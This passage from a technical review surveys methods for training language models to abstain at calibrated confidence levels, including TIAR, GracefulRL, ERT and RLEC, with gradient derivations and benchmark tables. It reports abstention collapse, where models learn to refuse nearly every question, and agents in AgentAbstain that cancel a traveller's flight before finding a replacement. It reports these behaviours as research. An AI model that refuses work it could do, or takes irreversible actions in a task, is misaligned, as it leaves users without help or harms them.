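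| Response | Fixed ternary reward | 1 − 2p as the reward | TIAR, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.89 | +1.26 | +1.89 |
| Wrong | −1.13 | −1.26 | −1.13 |
| Abstention | +0.38 | +0.63 | +0.88 |

An abstention reward of 1 − 2p reduces the advantage of the only correct answer by a third. The model therefore learns less from correct answers on difficult questions, where they are rare. TIAR leaves the correct answer's advantage unchanged and more than doubles the abstention's.

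TIAR leaves the threshold at 0.5, because the average adjustment is zero when q is 0.5. It also adds to the push toward abstaining in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for collapse. It makes no adjustment in a group without attempts, so it can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

#### Little evidence of a gain

*TIAR* reports training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG, with groups of eight. The paper tests the models on AbstentionBench and gives no results on CRAG. Because the experiments were expensive, every result comes from a single training run with one random seed, so readers cannot distinguish small differences from normal variation between runs.

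The differences are small. Using 1 − 2p as the reward lowered average accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31% and raised abstention F1 from 72.45% to 72.60%. Another seed could easily produce changes of this size, though the paper treats them as confirmation of the coupling problem. The Llama model trained with TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the one trained with the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss between the two methods, TIAR would do at least this well about 36% of the time. Its accuracy was higher on 11 of 24 datasets. Setting k to 0.3 gave worse results than setting it to 0 or 1, which is hard to explain if the adjustment has a steady effect.

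*TIAR* claims the best abstention F1 in five of six categories in its abstract, but claims the top score in only one category for Llama and two for Qwen in its results section. The reported averages are also difficult to reconcile. The fixed reward has an abstention F1 of 72.45% in the coupling experiment, while TIAR has 71.9% in the comparison of different values of k. These two averages may cover different datasets, since the fixed reward's accuracy is 67.07% in the first experiment and 72.7% in the second.

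## Changing the objective so that training does not get stuck on abstaining

The methods above change the reward for abstaining, but they still maximise expected reward. A model trained this way has very little to learn from once it abstains on almost everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, by Arora, Liu and colleagues, presents GracefulRL, a method that replaces expected reward with a different objective, meant to keep pushing the model toward correct answers however rare they have become.

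The method applies to any safe "fallback" from a task, such as abstaining from a question, undoing one's changes or handing the work to someone else. The reward is 1 for a success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error, so the break-even confidence t equals c.

### Why expected reward stops teaching

Suppose a model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. It has a score for each option, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes each score according to how much a small increase in that score would raise the objective. When the objective is expected reward, this gradient equals the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

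A model that answers correctly 1% of the time, abstains 98% of the time and errs 1% of the time has an average reward of 0.402 when c = 0.4. A correct answer earns about 0.6 more than this average, but the model produces one only 1% of the time, so the push toward success is 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), or about 0.006.

Arora and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient of expected reward shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the other two. The proof assumes a limit on how strongly the parameters can affect the model's scores. A vanishing gradient does no harm when the model nearly always succeeds, but a model that nearly always abstains needs a gradient to learn to answer more often.

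The problem was known in a more general form. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that a question's expected gradient vanishes when the model's responses to it earn nearly equal rewards, even if those rewards are far from the best possible. They thought language models were unlikely to produce nearly deterministic outputs outside extreme cases, but a model that replies "I don't know" to everything is such a case. They found that raising the learning rate did not solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised training helped. On some datasets, after supervised training on only 1% of the inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Similarly, the search agent that first imitated successful searches avoided collapse.

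Wrong answers can also strengthen the tendency to abstain. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Options worse than the dominant one lower the average reward, which makes the dominant one look good by comparison. If the model in the example succeeds 0.2% of the time and errs 1.8% of the time, the average reward falls to 0.394. Abstaining is now better than average, and the push toward it is 0.0059, almost five times the push toward success.

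The usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model does not prevent training from getting stuck on abstaining. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull back toward answering contains the same shrinking factor as the reward's push, so the two weaken together. Meanwhile, the average reward rises as the wrong answers that lowered it disappear, so a developer watching only the reward curve would think training was going well.

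### An objective built from logarithms

GracefulRL maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error),

where "no error" means either a success or a fallback. The derivative of log p is 1/p, which cancels the small probability that weakened the push under expected reward. In the example, the push toward success becomes about 0.6 × 0.99, or 0.59. The table shows how the two pushes change as abstention becomes more common, with c = 0.4.

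| Success / abstention / error (%) | Push toward success, expected reward | Push toward success, GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 0.058 | 0.54 |
| 1 / 98 / 1 | 0.006 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 / 99.8 / 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.60 |

The weights 1 − c and c follow from a more general method. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) maximises the log-probability of exceeding a reward threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. If an error earns 0, an abstention c and a success 1, any response without an error exceeds the thresholds below c, which are a fraction c of the total, and only a success exceeds the remaining 1 − c. At c = 0, abstention has no value and the objective reduces to log P(success), which was introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL; Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

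Arora and colleagues prove that the new gradient does not vanish as the model's probability of fallback, or of error, approaches 1, assuming that some change to the parameters can still make a better outcome more likely. The proof covers the exact gradient, averaged over all possible responses, but training has to estimate it from a sample of responses.

### The algorithm and the limits of sampling

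For each question, the algorithm takes three steps.

1. The model generates N responses, and a checker sorts them into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.
2. The algorithm divides 1 − c units of credit equally among the correct answers, and c units equally among all responses that are not wrong.
3. It subtracts the group's average credit from each response's credit and uses the result as the advantage.

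A smoothing constant, ε, is added to the number of responses in each division. The table gives the advantages for two groups of 16, with c = 0.4.

| Response | 1 correct, 14 abstentions, 1 wrong: ε = 0 | ε = 1 | 8 correct, 4 abstentions, 4 wrong: ε = 0 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.564 | +0.283 | +0.046 | +0.041 |
| Abstention | −0.036 | −0.017 | −0.029 | −0.026 |
| Wrong | −0.063 | −0.042 | −0.063 | −0.056 |

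Without smoothing, the only correct answer in the first group has about 12 times the advantage of each correct answer in the second. Such large weights make training noisy, because a single lucky guess can dominate an update. In the first group, smoothing roughly halves the advantages of the correct answer and the abstentions, and shrinks the wrong answer's advantage by about a third. In the second group, it shrinks all the advantages by only about 10%. But smoothing also introduces a bias proportional to ε. When Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with c = 0.4, the model earned more reward with ε = 1 than with ε = 0 throughout the first 400 steps.

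With 16 responses per question and a 1% success rate, only about 15% of groups (1 − 0.99^16) contain a correct answer to reinforce. Ramasubramanian and colleagues show that with a finite sample of N responses and the mean subtracted, the factor 1/p becomes (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1))/p, which never exceeds N − 1. In the example, this lowers the average push toward success from 0.59 to about 0.08 with 16 responses and 0.28 with 64. The push still vanishes as the success rate approaches zero, but at lower success rates than under expected reward.

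When a model has almost stopped answering, each of its groups contains at most one answer. Training then moves the model back toward answering only if q is high enough for the occasional correct answer to outweigh the wrong ones. The table gives the q required with 32 responses per question. This calculation is not in the paper.

| Method | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, subtracting the group mean | 0.40 | 0.80 |
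| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GracefulRL, ε = 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| GracefulRL, ε = 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

GracefulRL therefore makes it much easier to recover from near-total abstention, but recovery still depends on some ability to answer correctly.

### What the objective asks a model to do

Changing the objective also changes the best policy. Arora and colleagues do not derive the new policy, but the following calculation gives it for a question with a fixed q. If the model attempts an answer with probability h, it succeeds with probability hq and errs with probability h(1 − q). The objective is then

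(1 − c) log(hq) + c log(1 − h(1 − q)).

Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = (1 − c)/(1 − q). This reaches 1 when q equals c, so the best policy is to always answer when q is at least c, and otherwise to answer a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. The policy that maximizes expected reward has the same cut-off but never answers below it.

| q | Share answered at c = 0.4 | Share answered at c = 0.8 |
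|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

This policy gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − c on any question with q below c. At c = 0.4, it is wrong 60% of the time even on questions the model can almost never answer correctly. A developer who wants few errors therefore needs a high c, even if the harm from an error would justify only a moderate one. The benefit is that the model keeps attempting hard questions during training and may learn to solve them.

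Finite sampling makes the policy abstain more on the hardest questions. The earlier table implies that a model trained with 32 responses, c = 0.8 and ε = 1 can end up never answering questions whose q is below 0.2.

### A maze with a safe square

Arora and colleagues first tested the method on a small neural network that moves through a 15 × 15 maze. Reaching the goal, which is always possible within the 50-step limit, counts as a success. Reaching a safe square at the end of an open passage is much easier and counts as a fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of steps is an error. After brief pretraining on routes to both the goal and the safe square, the network reached the goal about 20% of the time.

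With c = 0.4, GRPO soon led the network to choose the safe square every time. So did RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. RLOO's results depended heavily on c:

- At c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and continued to make many errors.
- At c = 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes, but progress soon stalled.
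- At every tested value from 0.3 upward, it collapsed to the safe square.

The untrained network reached the goal about 20% of the time, so at c = 0.3 it did better by choosing the safe square. Settling on that policy was harmful because every maze was solvable and more practice could have raised the goal rate. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards more random behaviour, did not help. GRPO collapsed at every setting, and RLOO ended with either all fallbacks or, at the largest bonus, all errors.

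In runs with three random seeds, GracefulRL did better than two stronger alternatives after 20,000 training steps, reaching the goal more often at lower error rates. One alternative kept c at a fixed fraction of the network's current success rate. The other, which Mei and Osband analyse, reduces the influence of rare, bad actions on the update.

These runs used 64 attempts per update. When Arora and colleagues used 16 or 32 attempts with c = 0.8, GracefulRL collapsed too. This result fits the calculation for a model that has almost stopped answering. At c = 0.8 and ε = 1, such a model can recover only if its success rate is above 0.33 with 16 attempts, 0.20 with 32 and 0.11 with 64.

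Ramasubramanian and colleagues saw training get stuck in a similar way on a task without abstention. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite programs to run faster, with a reward equal to the speed-up, or 0 if the program gave wrong output. Copying the original program earned a safe reward of 1. Training with GRPO or RLOO converged on copying, with average rewards just below 1, while the log-based objective reached an average of 2.92. It produced correct programs less often, but some were so much faster that the average reward was still higher.

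### Mathematics

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, sampling 32 responses to each problem. They trained each model on five values of c at once, from 0 to 0.8, and used a sentence in the prompt to set the degree of caution. The next section examines this approach.

On AIME, a difficult math competition, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly at c = 0 and 8.9% at c = 0.8, while the share it answered correctly fell by only 3.1 percentage points. With one point for each correct answer and an error penalty of 1, its score rises from about −58 per hundred problems to about 9.

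At the cautious setting, c = 0.8, the model still makes more errors than the reward justifies. Its error rate of 79.1% at c = 0 means that it answered at most 20.9% of problems correctly there, and so at most 17.8% at c = 0.8. At least a third of its answers at c = 0.8 were therefore wrong, but answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of error is below one-fifth. The model's average reward was at most 0.76 per problem, compared with 0.8 for abstaining every time. This is consistent with the softer cut-off, although AIME problems may also be harder than those used in training.

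Ordinary methods were unstable here too. At c = 0.4, RLOO taught the smaller model to abstain on every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% correct answers and 58% abstentions. Tying the reward for abstaining to the model's success rate had the opposite effect, and the smaller model almost stopped abstaining after about 260 steps. The larger model abstained on about 30% of problems for a time, but its abstention rate fell below 0.5% around step 850.

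#### Comparison with confidence thresholding

Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence scores and is covered in a later section. They had the RLCR models answer only when their stated confidence exceeded a threshold that they varied. GracefulRL gave more correct answers than RLCR at the same error rate, for both model sizes, across four sets of mathematics problems combined.

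This does not show that learning to abstain works better than learning to report confidence. The smaller RLCR model used only three confidence values (0, 0.1 and 0.2) on the training problems, so a confidence threshold could do little to separate its answers. The larger one became less accurate on AIME after about step 400, even as its confidence scores generally improved. The two methods also used different objectives for learning to solve problems. Tajwar and colleagues found that the log objective outperformed GRPO and RLOO without abstention, so some of GracefulRL's advantage may come from better problem solving.

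#### Reasons the model gives for abstaining

The trained model often gave reasons for its uncertainty before abstaining. In a problem about drawing marbles from an urn, it derived an equation requiring the product of two whole numbers to equal 5/3. It pointed out that this was impossible, failed to find its algebra mistake, and replied "I don't know". In other cases, it cited the complexity of the problem or the time already spent. Such explanations can help a user, but they do not prove that the stated reason caused the model to abstain.

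### Minesweeper and actions that cannot be undone

In the third experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 played Minesweeper on a 6 × 6 board with six mines. Each turn, the model chose a cell to reveal, and numbers on the open cells showed how many neighbouring cells held mines. Clearing every safe cell was a success, revealing a mine was an error, and reaching the turn limit without doing either was a fallback. The model could reach the limit safely by choosing cells that were already open, which used up turns without changing the board.

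Arora and colleagues trained the model on games of eight turns and tested it on 500 new boards with a limit of 12.

| Method | c | Success (%) | Error (%) | Fallback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 20.6 |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4 | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6 | 5.6 | 20.8 |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

At c = 0.5, GracefulRL made far fewer errors than MaxRL and also won more games. Arora and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to play safely stays in positions it can still win. This is plausible because a program had checked that every board could be solved without guessing. But the table shows only one training run per setting, and c = 0.25 did not improve success, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

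MaxRL made errors much more often in the second half of the game. As the turns ran out, a safe move that left the board unfinished earned nothing, while a gamble might still win. With c = 0.5, the error rate stayed much lower through the final turn.

A confidence score attached to a finished answer is of little use in such a game, because the mine has already gone off. The same problem arises when language models act as agents. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one. The agents cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable replacement. They reported the failure, but the traveller was left with no reservation.

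Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. Each pair had one version that the agent should carry out and one that it should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using its tools, so a single decision at the start could not have been enough.

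An agent therefore has to decide repeatedly whether to continue, and it also has to know how to stop safely. In the maze it has to reach the safe square, and in a database it may have to restore an earlier state. A confidence score can indicate that continuing is risky, but it does not carry out these steps, so Arora and colleagues train the fallback as part of the agent's behaviour. They did not compare this with checking confidence before each move, which might work well in Minesweeper, where the safe alternative is to choose an open cell.

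They also have not tested GracefulRL on coding agents or long tasks, which they attribute to limited computing resources. They trained only on responses from the current model, so it is unknown how the method performs on responses from older versions, which large training systems often reuse. Finally, a developer has to define a fallback for each kind of task, and what counts as stopping safely may differ greatly between a mathematics problem and a half-finished change to a company's software.

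## Training one model to follow a confidence level stated in the prompt

Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each error penalty. The alternative is to train a single model to follow a confidence target, t, that the user states in the prompt. The model should answer only when its chance of being right, q, is above t. This turns Kalai and colleagues' idea of behavioural calibration into a training goal.

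For each training question, the designer picks a target t, states it in the prompt, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability q of being correct, answering earns (q − t)/(1 − t) on average, so the break-even confidence is t. When q is 0.7, answering gains 0.4 on average at a target of 0.5 and loses 2 at a target of 0.9, so the model should answer under the first prompt and abstain under the second. At a target of 0, this reward is the same as the binary reward.

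### What models do without this training

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models can to some extent follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt without this training. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, and first measured each model's confidence when abstaining was not an option. They later told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if the rating fell below a stated threshold. The models used their confidence to decide whether to abstain as the threshold varied.

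In a version of the task without a stated threshold, Kumaran and colleagues also altered Gemma's internal activations. Gemma abstained less often when they added a pattern associated with high confidence, and more often when they subtracted it. A model can therefore have a usable confidence signal, and some tendency to act on it, before anyone trains it to abstain.

Mohamadi and colleagues got a much weaker response from 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They stated an error penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 in the prompt and asked the models to maximise expected score. On MedQA, no model abstained on any of the 1,273 questions at any penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100, where a model should answer only if it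 is at least 99% confident.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt spelled out the steps, including the confidence rating, while Mohamadi and colleagues' prompt listed the points and left the model to work out the threshold.

### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) were the first to try training a model on varying targets, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first released in December 2025. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), uses the reward above and the instruction that Kalai and colleagues suggested for tests. They drew a random target between 0 and 1 for each training question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME.

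The model's abstention and error rates were about the same whatever confidence target the prompt set. It abstained too often even at a target of 0, where it should always answer, and often gave fewer correct answers than a model trained with a binary reward. It still gave wrong answers at a target of 1. Errors became rarer during training, so the model had learned some general caution, but its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the target rose.

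Wu and colleagues concluded that sampling targets makes optimization noisy, and the model struggles to learn one coherent strategy for the whole range. They then trained the model to state a confidence score instead, which the next section covers. Their results for ERT are preliminary and cover only the first 60 training steps.

Limited model capacity was another explanation offered at the time. According to He et al., Mohamadi et al. argued that a single model cannot optimize for every error penalty at once. Mohamadi et al. are less pessimistic in the current version of their paper, where they call the task an open optimization problem. A capacity limit would call for larger or separate models, while an optimization problem might need only a change to the training algorithm.

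### How GRPO hides the target

In October 2026, He and colleagues proposed a more specific cause: GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. As described earlier, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size in any group with only two distinct rewards. A model trained with a fixed penalty can therefore learn the wrong threshold. The damage is greater with confidence targets, because the reward distinguishes one target from another only by the size of the penalty.

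Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The table gives their advantages at a low and a high target.

| | t = 0.1 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −0.11 | −9 |
| Group mean | −0.08 | −6.75 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.048 | 3.90 |
| Wrong answer's advantage, with the division | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Abstention's advantage, with the division | +1.73 | +1.73 |
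| Wrong answer's advantage, without the division | −0.03 | −2.25 |
| Abstention's advantage, without the division | +0.08 | +6.75 |

The penalty and the standard deviation are both 81 times as large at a target of 0.9 as at 0.1, so they cancel and both prompts give the same push toward abstaining. In general, if a share ρ of the group receives the higher of two rewards, the advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for those responses and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the rest, and neither expression contains t. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the push is 81 times as strong at the higher target.

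A group that contains all three outcomes keeps some of the signal even with the division. If one of the six wrong answers had been correct, the abstentions' advantage would be −0.15 at a target of 0.1 and +1.21 at a target of 0.9, so training would discourage abstaining at the low target and encourage it at the high one. But such groups were rare, and groups with a single outcome, which provide no training signal, eventually became the most common.

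He and colleagues tested this explanation by running their own method with and without the division. Without it, the model learned to abstain more at higher targets, but with it the abstention curves for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 nearly overlapped, as they did when He and colleagues retrained ERT. This is good evidence that the division can prevent a model from learning to follow the target.

He et al. found that doubling ERT's groups from 8 responses to 16 did not solve the problem, even though larger groups are more likely to contain all three outcomes. It also roughly doubled the compute needed to generate the responses. On HotpotQA, groups with all three outcomes still disappeared quickly. On mathematics, more of them survived, but the curves for different targets still largely overlapped.

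### Why leaving out the division may not be enough

Mohamadi and colleagues had already trained a single model with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of rewards. For each MATH problem, they drew the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the five separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better.

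Their explanation is that a model can do fairly well by ignoring the stated penalty, λ. If its responses don't depend on λ, its average reward is the same as under a fixed penalty equal to the average λ. Training improves on this solution only if the model learns that using the stated penalty increases its reward.

Mohamadi and colleagues' scores suggest that a model gains very little on these problems by using the confidence target. The model trained at a fixed λ of 2 averages 0.654 per problem across the five penalties. Choosing the best of the five models for each penalty raises the average only to 0.685. The base model already solved most of these problems, so the right decision was usually to answer, whatever the penalty. Harder questions should give a model more incentive to use the target, because the best decision changes with it more often.

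The length of training may also have mattered. Mohamadi and colleagues reported results from the first 150 steps, while He and colleagues trained for about 585 steps. In one of their runs, the model began to behave clearly differently at different targets only after about 400 steps. Terven and colleagues compared rewards that vary with the stated threshold against a fixed-penalty control, but the results were inconclusive.

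### RLEC: keeping the signal without letting large penalties dominate

He and colleagues call their method RLEC, for reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets. It subtracts the group mean from each reward but leaves out the division. Without the division, a few groups with high targets can dominate an update, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. This can keep the model from learning what it should at lower targets and make training unstable.

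RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b controls how strongly the method shrinks the rewards at high targets.

| Response | Reward | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1 − t)^b | 1 | 1 − t |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −t(1 − t)^(b−1) | −t/(1 − t) | −t |

The expected reward for answering is now (1 − t)^(b−1) × (q − t). The first factor is positive for t below 1, so the expected reward is still positive exactly when q is greater than t. That factor does change the relative influence of different targets. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the abstentions' advantages are as follows.

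| b | t = 0.1 | t = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.083 | +6.75 | 81 |
| 0.5 | +0.079 | +2.13 | 27 |
| 1 | +0.075 | +0.68 | 9 |

A low b gives a strong signal but makes training unstable, and a high b does the reverse. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns to distinguish targets early and the updates become more stable later.

#### Training and overall results

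He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs, but one or both of the relevant paragraphs were sometimes missing. One training example in ten had a target confidence of 0, and the rest had targets drawn evenly from 0 to 0.9. The prompt told the model to work through the problem, assess its confidence honestly, and reply "I am not sure" if its confidence was below the target.

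They tested the models on eight benchmarks at ten targets, from 0 to 0.9. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. The models trained with a binary reward, TruthRL's reward or ERT barely changed their behavior. A 4-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to respond to the target, which counts against the capacity explanation, at least for targets up to 0.9.

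The model also kept its ability to solve problems. At a target of 0, which requires it to answer, it answered 57.4% of all test questions correctly, compared with 58.2% for the model trained with a binary reward. For the 30B model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

Although the 4B model responded to the target stated in the prompt, only about 81% of its answers were correct when the target was 0.9.

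#### Where the model misses its targets

How far the accuracy of a model's answers falls below the target depends heavily on the kind of question. He and colleagues measured this shortfall at each of ten targets, counting it as zero when the model met the target, and averaged the results. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points, along with the 4B model's accuracy when it had to answer.

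| Benchmark | 4B RLEC: accuracy at t = 0 (%) | 4B, binary reward: shortfall | 4B, RLEC: shortfall | 30B, binary reward: shortfall | 30B, RLEC: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.5 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.8 | 25.8 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 67.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (four science subjects) | 67.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
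| GPQA | 36.2 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 14.2 | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 4.8 | 38.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| All questions pooled | 57.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The 30B model's pooled shortfall is only 0.1 points because high accuracy on the larger benchmarks, which contain many questions the model can answer, offsets its failures on factual questions. That average is little help to a user who asks only questions like those in SimpleQA-Verified. On this benchmark, about 8% of the 4B model's answers were correct across the nonzero targets, barely more than when it had to answer every question.

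He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, so the target has less room to separate solvable questions from unsolvable ones. Missing knowledge explains the low accuracy, but not why the model still answers so many questions. With accuracy near 5%, a model that followed its target would abstain on nearly every question when the target is 0.5 or higher.

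The 30B model did become more cautious on SimpleQA-Verified. He and colleagues also calculated a score that gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over the ten targets. The score rose from −0.309 with the binary reward to −0.132 with RLEC, which is still below the 0 that the model would have scored by abstaining on every question. The shortfall stayed almost the same, so the model was answering fewer questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate.

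A shortfall of zero doesn't prove that a model follows the target either. On GSM8K, the model trained with a binary reward met every target because it was right on 93% of the problems. Wu and colleagues set out a second condition that would detect unnecessary caution, which the shortfall doesn't measure. Among the questions a model declines at target t, the share it could have answered correctly should be below t.

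#### Comparison with confidence scores

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model to report a confidence score. They had the RLCR model answer only when its score reached the target. The results below pool all questions.

| Model | Method | Shortfall (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | RLCR | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| 30B | RLCR | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 0.1 | 0.261 |

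RLEC's much smaller shortfall at 4B is probably a result of how the measure treats total abstention. If a model answers nothing at some target, He and colleagues count its accuracy as zero. A model that met every other target but answered nothing at 0.9 would have an average shortfall of exactly 9.0 points, which is the figure for the 4B RLCR model on four of the eight benchmarks and in the pooled results. On GSM8K, where that model was right on 93% of problems, total abstention at 0.9 is the only plausible cause. The 4B RLEC model's shortfall of 9.0 on AIME probably has the same explanation. The score avoids this problem, and it favours RLCR at 4B and RLEC at 30B.

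#### Small changes in the target

He and colleagues also tested how finely the target controls the model. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, they raised the target in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95 and sampled 1,024 responses to each problem at each step. Abstention rose steadily, apart from small fluctuations, and accuracy generally met or exceeded the target. Wrong answers fell much faster than correct ones. At low targets the share of correct answers hardly changed, so the model was mostly abstaining when it would have been wrong. The pattern continued between 0.90 and 0.95, although training had never used targets that high.

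The model also appears to adjust how often it abstains as its ability improves. When He and colleagues raised the 30B model's output limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in both training and testing, its AIME accuracy at a target of 0 rose from 27% to 39%. On held-out mathematics problems from the training source, the model with the longer limit abstained less at high targets than the one with the shorter limit, but it still abstained more at higher targets than at lower ones. A model that had only learned to associate a target of 0.9 with a certain rate of abstention would probably not change in this way.

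### How much the reward schedule contributes

He and colleagues trained the 4B model with several fixed values of b as well as the rising schedule. The results are for all questions pooled.

| Reward | Does abstention vary with the target? | Accuracy at t = 0 (%) | Shortfall (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b rises from 0 to 1 | Yes, from around mid-training | 57.4 | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| b = 0 | Yes, but with sharp fluctuations | 57.0 | 1.0 | 0.222 |
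| b = 0.5 | Yes, after about 400 steps | 57.2 | 0.8 | 0.222 |
| b = 1 | Hardly | 58.3 | 2.9 | 0.198 |
| Binary | Hardly | 58.2 | 4.9 | 0.167 |

The failure at b = 1 shows that leaving out the division is not sufficient, which fits Mohamadi and colleagues' experience. According to He and colleagues, the failure occurs because no reward gap depends on the target. This is true of the gap between right and wrong answers, which is always 1, but the gap between an abstention and a wrong answer is t. The abstentions in the example therefore still have nine times the advantage at t = 0.9 that they have at t = 0.1. The signal at b = 1 is weaker but still present, and apparently it must be stronger for the model to start distinguishing targets. Under the rising schedule, the model continued to distinguish them after b had increased.

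The evidence for the schedule is weak. Fixed values of 0 and 0.5 both gave a smaller shortfall and a higher score than the schedule did. The schedule preserves accuracy best among the settings that respond to the target, which is why He and colleagues prefer it, but its lead is less than half a point overall. The largest difference is on AIME 2024, where the schedule reached 19.8% and the two fixed values about 16%. That is a difference of about one of the benchmark's 30 problems, and He and colleagues trained each setting only once.

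The table also shows that a model can score well on average while ignoring the target. With b = 1, the model's behavior hardly changed between targets, yet it scored 0.198, not far below the schedule's 0.214. On AIME it scored higher than the schedule, 0.073 compared with 0.056. A model can get most of the available reward by being moderately cautious on every prompt.

### Using words instead of numbers

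GracefulRL, the method in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, also trains a single model to adjust its caution, but uses instructions in ordinary language. During training, each mathematics problem ended with one of five sentences, each with its own reward, c, for abstaining.

| Instruction | c |
|---|---|
| Always attempt an answer, even when unsure | 0 |
| Be optimistic but mindful of mistakes | 0.2 |
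| Be balanced, leaning toward an attempt | 0.4 |
| Be moderately careful and check the approach first | 0.6 |
| Be quite careful and avoid guessing | 0.8 |

(The sentences are paraphrased, apart from the last.)

The model learned to respond to these instructions. The large fall in AIME errors reported earlier is the difference in errors between the instruction that most encouraged answering and the one that most encouraged abstaining.

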